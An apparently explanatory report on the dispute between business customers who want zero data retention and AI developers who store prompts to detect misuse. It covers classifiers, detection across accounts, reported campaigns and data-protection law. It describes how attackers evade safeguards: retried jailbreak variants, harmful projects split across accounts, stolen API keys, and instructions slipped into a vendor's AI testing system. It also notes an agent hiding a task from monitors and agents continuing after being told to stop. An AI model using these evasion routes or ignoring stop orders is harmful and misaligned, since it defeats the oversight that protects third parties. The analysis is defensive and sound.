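# Customer Control of Data and Misuse Monitoring by AI Developers

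## What customers want hidden and what developers want to see

Businesses and governments that build on AI models send them some of their most sensitive text, including loan files, patient notes, source code and draft contracts. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the strongest models and set the rules for their use. These companies also check for misuse, such as fraud, computer break-ins and work on weapons, so they can stop it. This misuse monitoring depends partly on stored records of what people asked and what the model answered. Many organisations don't want these records to exist outside their own systems. Some also want to know whose law applies to their data and whether anyone can switch the model off.

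Four parties are usually involved. The developer trained the model and sets its usage rules. The customer is the organisation that uses the model in its own business or product. The end user is the person or program that sends requests through the customer's account or product. A cloud platform often sits between the customer and the developer. It is a company that hosts models for others through a service such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

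The conflict intensified in 2026, when models became able to work through long tasks on their own and to find and exploit software flaws, an ability Anthropic described in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026). In June, Anthropic began storing data from all use of its most capable models for 30 days. By early September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced systems meant to look for misuse without staff reading customers' prompts.

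### The path of a request

Suppose a bank has built an assistant for its loan officers on Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and uses the model through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). A loan officer pastes in a company's accounts and asks for a summary of the risks. The bank's software receives the request first. It will probably add instructions and documents from the bank's files, and it can log everything, so the bank's administrators can read the exchange. If the bank had bought the assistant from a software vendor, the vendor's systems would also handle the text and might keep a copy.

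The software then sends the bundle over an encrypted connection to Bedrock, with credentials that identify the bank's account. The encryption protects the text only in transit, because the model needs readable text to work on. Another company may handle the decryption. OpenAI, for example, uses the network firm Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses inside the chosen region.

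A real-time classifier, a program that can block text without storing it, may check each request before the model answers and each answer before it is sent. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, runs such a filter while it processes each prompt, and the filter keeps no text. The model doesn't retain the exchange after answering either. Short-lived copies can still exist. For example, OpenAI may hold an encrypted intermediate form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it, so that it can process repeated prompts faster.

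After the answer goes back through Bedrock and the bank's software to the loan officer, a copy may remain for misuse monitoring. The retention window is how long a developer or platform keeps prompts and answers so that it can analyse them together. For the Fable models, this window is up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS holds the text and its staff may review it, but it does not pass the text to Anthropic. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access. If the bank lets AWS process requests in other regions, the copy is stored where the processing happened, which may not be the bank's home region. In June, by contrast, customers had to agree that their prompts and answers would go to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

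Who can read a customer's prompts depends on the route by which the customer reaches the model, as well as on the model itself. When a customer uses an OpenAI model in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft runs the model and OpenAI receives nothing. If Microsoft's system detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of prompts and answers for review, first by software and then, where necessary, by Microsoft employees. Foundry also offers Claude models, but Anthropic operates that service itself, on its own infrastructure for all the models and also on Azure machines for some, according to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. On the Azure machines, text that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure, where Anthropic can review it. Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer for the Fable models for up to 30 days and lets authorised Google employees assess what its classifiers flag. In August 2026 it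 also required customers of Fable 5 to share that data with Anthropic.

### What a developer may hold

It helps to separate four things that a developer may have, because promises about one of them often leave the others alone.

Content is the text itself: prompts, uploaded files and answers. Most of the public argument concerns content.

Data about requests includes their time and volume, the account they came from, the model they used and the scores that classifiers gave them. OpenAI calls much of this "system data", a category in which it lists account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. A customer can choose the region where OpenAI stores its content, but that choice does not cover system data. Anthropic likewise keeps classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems, even when it runs the model on Azure. None of this data contains prompts,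 but it can show which team is busy and when, and whether a classifier has scored the team's requests as risky.

Identity covers who the customer is and, sometimes, who the end user is. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, establish who a customer is and what it wants the service for, before or during access. A developer may know the bank in the example well but know nothing about the loan officer, whose requests arrive under the bank's credentials. It learns more when people sign in to its service directly, and OpenAI counts profiles of such users, for instance a customer's staff, among its system data. For a few models, identity determines who gets access at all. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of models that need extra safeguards, limits the Mythos models to approved partners.

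Developers can also cut off access, sometimes without reading a customer's prompts, by blocking a request, closing an account or withdrawing a model. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer that breaks the terms or fails to answer questions about its use. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

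Under zero data retention (ZDR), neither the developer nor the cloud platform stores prompts and answers after the answer has been returned, apart from stated exceptions. One exception common across the industry is for apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires developers to report. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it keeps images flagged as possible cases for manual review, even under ZDR. ZDR changes little else. The developer still has the customer's account and usage figures, and can still suspend the account. Real-time classifiers also still run, and Anthropic applies them to all traffic, including that of ZDR customers.

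### What a customer wants to control

Customers use the term "data sovereignty" for control over where their data is stored, whose laws apply to it, who can read it and who can cut off the service. Governments used such language first. Forlini (2026) reported in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that during 2026 companies took up the related phrase "sovereign AI" to mean control over the chips, cloud systems and models their work depends on.

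Place, one of the four parts, covers both where a provider stores data and where it processes it, which can be different countries. OpenAI offers customers in Australia, Canada or Japan storage at home but does not promise to process their data there, while in the United States and Europe it offers both. For Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic gives a choice between processing anywhere and, for models that run on Azure, processing in the United States. An article by InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial firms and said that one client, a large bank, bars Claude through Foundry because there is no European option. This is a single anonymous comment, but Foundry does lack that option for Claude.

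Which courts and agencies can give orders about data depends on who holds it as well as where it is stored. An American company that stores records in Frankfurt is still subject to American authorities. Legal duties can also override promises to delete data. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they will keep text past the usual 30 days if the law requires it.

Encryption can limit who can read customers' data. With customer-managed keys, the customer holds the encryption keys, and nobody can read the stored data without them. These keys protect only the data stores they cover, and Google Cloud does not use them for its abuse-monitoring logs, which its employees may open. Some customers also care where the people who read their data are located. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses reviewers based there.

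Continuity means that the service keeps working whatever the developer or its government decides. Before June 2026 this was a fairly abstract worry for most buyers. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that the brief shutoff that month increased Europe's desire for its own AI. Governments can also object to a developer's hold over them as customers. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) recounts that talks between Anthropic and the US Department of War stalled in February because Anthropic would not drop two limits on use, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. By Anthropic's account, the Secretary of War then moved to label the company a "supply chain risk".

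The customer's four concerns do not match the developer's four holdings one to one. Keys and zero data retention (ZDR) control who can read content, but they do not protect continuity. A bank that stores every log itself still loses the model if the developer withdraws it. Some promises about where data is kept do not cover data about requests, and few people outside the companies know exactly what that data includes.

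### The two positions

This dispute mostly does not affect ordinary consumers, because developers already store their conversations. Anthropic announced the 30-day rule in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* and said that nothing would change for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. OpenAI does not extend its ZDR controls to its consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Many businesses have also long accepted some storage, since OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. The dispute matters most to the businesses, public bodies and cloud customers that had obtained ZDR, or that cannot do without it under the law or their contracts.

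The first reason customers object to developers storing their data is that they owe duties to others. A law firm holds privileged papers and a bank holds non-public information about its clients, and rules govern who may see either. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers told Anthropic that anyone who looks at such material must be one of their own trained and cleared staff. Letting an outsider hold or see it is a breach, however well the developer behaves. Adding a company that stores data also means notifying every client and changing contracts. Customers add that they cannot easily verify a promise to delete records or keep employees out of them, whereas a record that was never made cannot be stolen or demanded by a court. Some fear that the developer will one day use what it learns from their work to compete with them. Customers also already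 monitor their own staff for wrongdoing. On this view, a developer that insists on storage asks thousands of honest organisations to expose every request they make so that it can search for a few criminals, most of whom are somebody else's customers.

Developers reply that a capable attacker can make each request look like an honest customer's. Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave reporters an example, published by Axios, in which a person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A classifier that sees each question alone may have no reason to block any of them. Anthropic has seen attackers use credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to notice without a view of normal and abnormal traffic. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts, so that no single customer can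 see all of it, however well it monitors its own staff. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, or trick for getting around its safeguards, so someone has to look through past records to find the attackers who get through. The victims of a missed attack are often outsiders who never agreed to any contract about data. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said that it expected the 30-day rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow, but that it considered the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

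## What can be detected in one request and what needs stored records

Anthropic's case for the 30-day rule is that real-time classifiers miss harmful use when no single request looks harmful. These programs stop a good deal of misuse, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The dispute is over how much harmful use they miss this way, and whether finding it requires the stored text or whether something less revealing would be enough.

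### How a real-time classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main part is a smaller language model, which Anthropic trained on artificial conversations that follow written rules about what to allow and what to block. This classifier checks the prompt first. As the main model writes its answer, the classifier checks the answer together with the prompt, a batch of words at a time, so it can cut the answer off midway. An older version checked answers without the prompt, and testers got past it with answers that looked harmless on their own.

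Running such a classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing, so the final version works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the main model's own internal activity that takes almost no extra computing. It passes doubtful exchanges to the second stage, which adds a separate classifier and decides whether to block. A false alarm at the first stage adds only a little computing, so Anthropic can set the probe to flag exchanges readily. On real traffic the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and none found a trick that drew highly detailed answers to all eight test questions.

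Those are good results in a narrow field, but outside it the text often does not show what someone intends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins for state-supported programmes. The same work can lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic had aimed its biological classifier at known weapons, so the classifier let most of the requests through.

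A classifier also has to be running to detect misuse. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Exchanges from a gap like that can be checked later only if they were stored.

Models don't remember earlier turns by themselves, so the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. A classifier checking a single request can then read all of it, but it can't see a conversation the same person held yesterday or one an accomplice is holding from another account.

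### Patterns that spread over many requests

The simplest such pattern is the retry. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A classifier that blocks 999 out of 1,000 variations still lets the attacker through. Anyone looking at the whole series would have closed the account well before the successful attempt.

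A harmful project can also be split into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things, but never directly asked how to build a bomb. The researchers also wrote 50 hard biology questions that well-guarded models mostly refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly, and about half when the questions were broken into pieces. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of that half.

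The parts may also come from several accounts, or through an honest company's account using stolen credentials. In the second case the request arrives with a valid key, and a classifier that judges only its text can't detect that the company has never before sent traffic at three in the morning or on this subject. OpenAI also includes among these patterns threats that pose as routine research, and AI agents that keep acting after being told to stop.

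### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier detects a weak sign of misuse, perhaps a question about how security software spots intruders, in 1% of honest requests and 5% of malicious ones. Blocking a request on that basis would not be sensible, because nearly everyone who asks is honest. But over 300 stored requests, the sign should appear about 3 times in an honest account and about 15 times in a malicious one.

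Suppose the service has 100,000 honest accounts and 10 malicious ones, and raises an alarm when an account reaches a set number of signs. If the signs occur independently, the chance that an account shows exactly *k* of them is about e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, where *m* is the expected number, here 3 or 15. The share of accounts that set off the alarm is the sum of these chances from the alarm level upwards.

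| Requests on record | Alarm at | Malicious accounts caught (of 10) | Honest accounts flagged (of 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 signs | 9.6 | 380 |
| 300 | 12 signs | 8.2 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 sign | 3.9 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 2 signs | 0.9 | 470 |

With only 10 requests on record, the expected number of signs is 0.1 for an honest customer and 0.5 for an attacker, and no alarm level works well. A service that reacts to a single sign flags thousands of honest customers and misses most of the attackers, and one that waits for two signs misses nearly all of them. The length of the record therefore matters a great deal, even though each sign is just as weak in a long record as in a short one.

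With a threshold of 9 signs, the service catches almost every attacker but also raises many false alarms. Only about one flagged account in 40 is malicious, because honest accounts outnumber malicious ones by 10,000 to one. The service can't close 390 accounts on that evidence, so someone has to look at what the accounts were doing. With a threshold of 12, it flags only about 15 accounts, roughly half of them malicious, but it misses two attackers. Anthropic likewise says that a person who reviews its alerts can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. There is a separate dispute over whether that person should work for the developer or the customer.

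Real traffic would be harder to classify. A security company or a virology laboratory might show the sign in 5% of its legitimate requests, and then counting more requests would not help distinguish it from an attacker.

### Tests on whole accounts

Researchers call a detector "stateful" if it takes earlier requests into account. Brown and colleagues tested one on simulated users, each with between 10 and 400 past requests. It scored every prompt as it arrived, kept the 30 most suspicious for each user, and gave those to a language model that labelled the user harmful or benign. The researchers measured each detector by its chance of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An off-the-shelf classifier that judged prompts one at a time scored 0.60 on harmful questions split into parts. Judging whole users raised one large model's score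 from 0.71 to 0.86, but a smaller model they had trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. When the simulated attackers hid their harmful requests among many ordinary ones, false alarms rose sharply for every detector. Even a detector scoring 0.86 would raise mostly false alarms if one customer in 10,000 were an attacker.

Keeping more history does not by itself improve detection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and the only monitor that caught it kept a running tally of suspicion.

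All of this assumes that the service knows which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against attackers whose accounts could not be connected, and every one either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests. These defences had to block or allow each request before it was answered. A developer can also search its records later and ban accounts, so the result does not rule out finding such attackers eventually. But it suggests that storing more text would not show which accounts belong together. Better evidence of who holds each account might, which is one reason developers want identity checks.

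### Campaigns that developers have reported

Most of the real cases come from developers' own threat reports. According to the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. In the best-known case, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and traced it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. It gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent out of context. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them.

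Some cases from 2026 closely fit the developers' argument. Anthropic found a China-based app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude played most of the people. In two weeks of April, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 real users. Each exchange read like ordinary role-play, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Another customer used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence buyers despite European trade controls. The requests were for things like price quotes and tender documents, and Anthropic called them "individually mundane".

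In other cases, detection depended on the link between accounts. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware author who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation and then abandoned it, so the history of any one account would have shown almost nothing. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the model refused direct requests from people with apparent ties to Russian-speaking criminal groups but supplied ordinary-looking pieces of code. The operator then worked on the same code across several conversations, which OpenAI read as a sign of continuing development. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had given this group anything it could not have got elsewhere.

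The largest numbers come from what Anthropic calls illicit distillation, in which a rival company harvests a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak. It says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts belonging to the reseller networks behind such campaigns. A developer may hold this kind of data about requests even for customers with ZDR.

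Developers also use information from outside their own systems. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably Chinese, that OpenAI connected to accounts on X that posted what ChatGPT had written. Another OpenAI case study titled *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic's investigation of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenaries. A developer that receives a tip still needs stored records to look up what the named accounts did, and under ZDR it would find no text.

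The developers selected these cases and made the attributions themselves. Outsiders can partly check some of them. Microsoft, for example, published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. But the developers seldom report which signal came first, so readers usually cannot tell whether a campaign was detected through stored text, account data or a classifier flagging one request.

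### Stolen keys and hijacked tools

Stolen credentials are the strongest argument for monitoring business customers, because an honest customer's account can still carry an attacker's traffic. Programs identify themselves to a model with an API key, a secret string tied to the customer's account. Anthropic describes several groups that stole such keys and used them to run attacks. A thief can resell a key or use it to get computing at the owner's expense, and is harder to identify because the activity appears under the owner's name.

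Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective used one company's key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe other targets. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with the owners' traffic. By Anthropic's count, the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

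Attackers have also stolen keys by manipulating companies' own AI tools. A Russian-speaking group slipped malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system and obtained the vendor's keys for several developers' models. The group then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. In all these cases the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, and Anthropic says they did not breach its own.

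A customer's own logs may not reveal this kind of theft, because someone with the bank's key can send requests straight to the developer or cloud platform, bypassing the bank's software. The bank might notice a strange bill, but the company that receives the requests can see them directly.

### How much misuse came through zero-retention accounts

The published evidence is weakest on what share of misuse came through ZDR customers or large companies. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical, so they can't be used to estimate that share. The same problem affects Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, because it chose accounts for which it had enough detail. An account with no stored text would have had little chance of being included, so even a complete count of the known cases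 would probably understate how much misuse ZDR hides.

One biological case did involve ZDR directly. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and that used a ZDR service to hide the scientists' text. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through other companies that had ZDR.

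This case supports both sides. It shows that people who want to avoid scrutiny seek out zero data retention (ZDR). But a real-time classifier, which ZDR permits, flagged the activity first. The platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside the ZDR channel, and Anthropic probably got much of its information about them from those accounts.

Anthropic now requires storage for its Fable and Mythos models, but only one case of misuse in its September 2026 report, a distillation case, involved them. Anthropic attributes the absence of malicious cyber activity on its strongest models to their extra safeguards. The cases show that records help to find misuse, but estimating how much more Anthropic would find by also storing the text of customers who had ZDR is a matter of judgement.

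### What counts, scores and fingerprints could do

Much of the detection described so far does not need the full text. The worked example used only a count of signs for each account. Retries of a blocked request produce repeated high classifier scores, which a developer could add up without keeping the prompts. Sudden changes in volume, timing or network address may reveal a stolen key, though a careful thief can keep those changes small, as the hacktivist tried to do.

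A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and it is always the same for the same text. Fingerprints would suit cases where many accounts send identical passages. Alibaba's operators, for example, inserted the same prompt into every request. Fingerprints would do little against attackers who vary their wording. Looser codes can match similar texts, but they reveal more about the contents.

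Projects split into harmless-looking parts are the hardest to catch this way, because a person or program has to read the parts together. The developer still might not need every prompt. Brown and colleagues' detector kept at most 30 prompts per user out of as many as 400, although those 30 were the ones that looked most sensitive.

A developer that keeps only classifier scores cannot go back and reread the requests, so it has to decide in advance which signs of misuse to measure. If it learns in October about a trick that attackers used in September, it cannot search September's scores for it unless a classifier was already measuring it. A reviewer also cannot clear an honest virologist from a score alone. These limits seem to me the best reason for keeping the text somewhere, but they don't settle who should hold it.

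### Why 30 days

Anthropic's help page explains why the company needs to keep text for a time, but not why it chose 30 days rather than 7 or 90.

In the invented example, if every account sends 10 requests a day, 30 days of records contain the 300 requests used above. Seven days contain only 70, and an alarm at 4 signs would then catch fewer than five of the ten attackers while flagging about 580 honest accounts. With 90 days of records, an alarm at 25 signs would catch practically all ten and flag about one honest account. Ninety days is therefore better than 30 for detection alone, but customers have an interest in a short record, so any limit is a compromise. Companies outside AI also face pressure to shorten retention. The surveillance firm Flock Safety cut its retention to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews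 Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

The number of days of text a company stores hardly matters for detecting fast attacks. At its peak the Alibaba campaign sent roughly 850 exchanges a day from each account, and the espionage group of 2025 often sent several requests a second, so one day's text would have been enough. A longer window helps with slow and patient users, such as the researcher who spent several weeks planning bird-flu experiments with Claude, or the thieves who kept using one key for three weeks. It also gives investigators time. Anthropic's ten days of mapping in 2025 took longer than a seven-day window would have allowed, although the company keeps text its systems have flagged for longer than the usual limit. Thirty days covers most of these cases. It is also OpenAI's ordinary limit for abuse-monitoring logs, so the number may be based as much on convention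 as on calculation.

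## Why customers refuse to let a developer store their prompts

Many customers care less about how long a developer keeps their prompts than about a copy existing outside their control. Most of the rules they cite allow a developer to store prompts under a contract with safeguards, so much of the dispute can be negotiated.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers prompts that contain information about identifiable people. When a bank sends a loan file to a model, the bank is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The developer is its processor, the party that handles the data for the controller. Under Article 28, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless European or national law requires otherwise. A processor that decides to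 use the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use.

When a developer's model summarises a loan file for a bank, the developer is following the bank's instructions. Keeping the file for 30 days to look for spies and thieves is harder to classify, because the developer chose that purpose and a customer who wants the model has to accept it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the company as the processor, meaning the party that handles data on the customer's instructions, for requests that reach it directly. It gives that role to the cloud provider for requests made through Amazon Bedrock. The argument for calling the developer a processor is that customers instruct it to monitor their requests when they accept its terms. European regulators, however, look at who really makes the decisions, whatever the contract says, so a developer could well be a controller, the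 party that decides why and how data is used, for the stored copy.

A developer could legally store a bank's prompts as a second data controller under the GDPR, but it would need its own legal ground, most likely its "legitimate interests". The GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security among such interests. The developer would also have to inform the people named in the files, unless that took disproportionate effort, and answer their requests for access. The bank would have to justify giving the developer personal data. A bank's lawyers may reasonably prefer a supplier that avoids these issues by not storing prompts.

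The GDPR's data-minimisation rule limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and a related rule limits how long anyone may keep it. A developer could defend keeping prompts for 30 days by showing that it would miss many more attackers with a shorter record. But necessity also depends on the alternatives, so the developer's own copy becomes harder to defend if it can catch most attackers using counts of warning signs, or if customers can hold the text themselves. A developer that starts to offer either alternative weakens its legal case for keeping its own copy.

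### Health records

Under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, hospitals and insurers can let an outside company handle patients' records if it signs a business associate agreement, a contract that sets out what it may do with them. The rule printed in *Uses and disclosures* (2014), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), requires the company to protect the records, report breaches and bind its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the records if feasible, but the rule does not require it to delete them as soon as it finishes a task. HHS's guidance on cloud services leaves limits on retention to the parties' agreements.

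A developer with zero data retention (ZDR) still needs this contract, because receiving patient records makes it a business associate even if it deletes them seconds later. Encryption does not remove the need either, because HHS counts a cloud provider as a business associate even when it stores only encrypted records and has no decryption key (ZwillGen, 2016).

The developers' own terms show that HIPAA does not ban them from storing prompts. In 2024 Anthropic offered its business associate agreement only to customers who qualified for zero retention, which could easily have led hospitals to think the law required it. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* let hospitals use the covered models, with their 30-day retention, through specially configured services. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* allows patient data in its API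 under a signed agreement and an arrangement called Modified Retention, "even if data is retained".

It is still unclear whether a developer acting as a hospital's business associate may use the hospital's records to monitor for misuse. A business associate may generally use records only as the hospital could, but the contract may also allow uses for the associate's "proper management and administration". Stopping criminals from abusing the service arguably fits that phrase. A search meant to protect strangers from attack fits it less well, so a careful hospital would want the contract to name misuse monitoring.

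### Lawyers and their clients

Lawyers must keep their clients' information confidential and protect privilege, the rule that keeps lawyer-client communications out of evidence. A client can lose privilege by sharing those communications with outsiders. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter.

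The ruling that drew the most attention was *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal judge in New York held that prosecutors could read a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner had written to Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena, and FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges when they searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes that Heppner used the consumer version of Claude, and that the judge's two main reasons were that the exchanges were not confidential and that Heppner had not made them at a lawyer's direction.

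*Heppner* is weaker evidence against retention than it first appears. The agents found the documents in the defendant's home, so Anthropic's storage played no part in the search. The judge did consider that Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed it to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. A business contract that forbids training and limits disclosure puts a law firm in a much better position. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that reading the decision as an automatic loss of privilege overstates it, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs it with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected work that a litigant had prepared with AI. Lawyers have also kept privileged papers with email and cloud companies for years. *Heppner* does not settle the harder case, in which a developer's employee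 opens a privileged memo because a classifier flagged it.

Court orders in individual cases can be stricter than the general rules. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case, *Airbnb v. Tillman*, in which a protective order covered confidential files. The order required a party to certify in writing that it had safeguards for deletion, access and security before using an AI tool on the files. Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder of Airbnb's files without this certification. He argued that the files had never left the local drive, but on 2 December 2026 the judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting them. A firm under such an order needs a supplier whose deletion terms it can certify. A supplier that keeps a copy for a fixed 30 days might not qualify, depending on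 the wording.

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court barred "open-loop" AI tools for everything the parties exchanged as evidence and required closed ones, to prevent the material from being permanently exposed. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, stresses that the ban applied only to that case. Smith was writing for Everlaw, which sells document-review software.

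### Banks' non-public information

Banks hold several kinds of confidential information, which fall under different rules. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 US law, covers customers' personal financial details. A bank may share these with a service provider, but regulators expect the bank to choose the provider carefully, restrict it by contract and monitor it. The Act also permits disclosures to prevent fraud.

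Information that could move a share price, such as news of a planned merger, needs tighter handling. US securities firms must have procedures to prevent its misuse, and in practice they track who has seen what. If a reviewer at the developer read it in a prompt, that record would be incomplete, because the firm wouldn't know the reviewer's name. This helps explain why banks told Anthropic that only their own cleared staff should look at flagged text.

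The strictest rules cover what bank examiners write about a bank. The Federal Reserve treats these findings as its own property. The bank may share them with a technology provider only if the service requires it and a contract bars the provider from using them for anything else. Misuse monitoring serves the developer as much as the bank, so the contract would have to define it as part of the service. Even these rules restrict the purpose of storage rather than storage itself, and many financial firms must already keep their own business communications for years.

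### Court orders and foreign governments

Customers' fear that someone will demand stored text has a precedent. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The order covered the consumer ChatGPT plans, the Team plan for small businesses and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports OpenAI's statement that ZDR customers were unaffected because the company had never had their data.

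OpenAI fought the order and said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved logs. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. By then, OpenAI could have held more than five months of chats from a user whose chats should have been deleted within 30 days. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

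I think this is the customers' strongest argument. A lawsuit they had no part in overrode a promise to delete their data, and ZDR protected those who had it. Keeping the logs on the customer's own servers may protect customers less than ZDR does. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed whether a court could reach such logs in a suit against the developer. American courts can order a party to produce records within its "control", which can include records someone else holds if the party has a right to obtain them. If a developer has a contractual right to fetch its customers' records, a court might therefore order it to produce them.

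Governments can also demand the data a provider stores. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control when they receive a valid order, even if they store it abroad. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order does not by itself justify a transfer without the support of an international agreement, so a provider can face conflicting duties. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data. He added that this had not happened.

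American investigators generally need a warrant for the content of communications, and a provider can challenge some orders. The Act does not require providers to keep records or decrypt data they cannot read, so ZDR and customer-held keys reduce what investigators can obtain with an order. Moving the records from an American developer to an American cloud platform does not reduce it, because both companies are subject to the same law.

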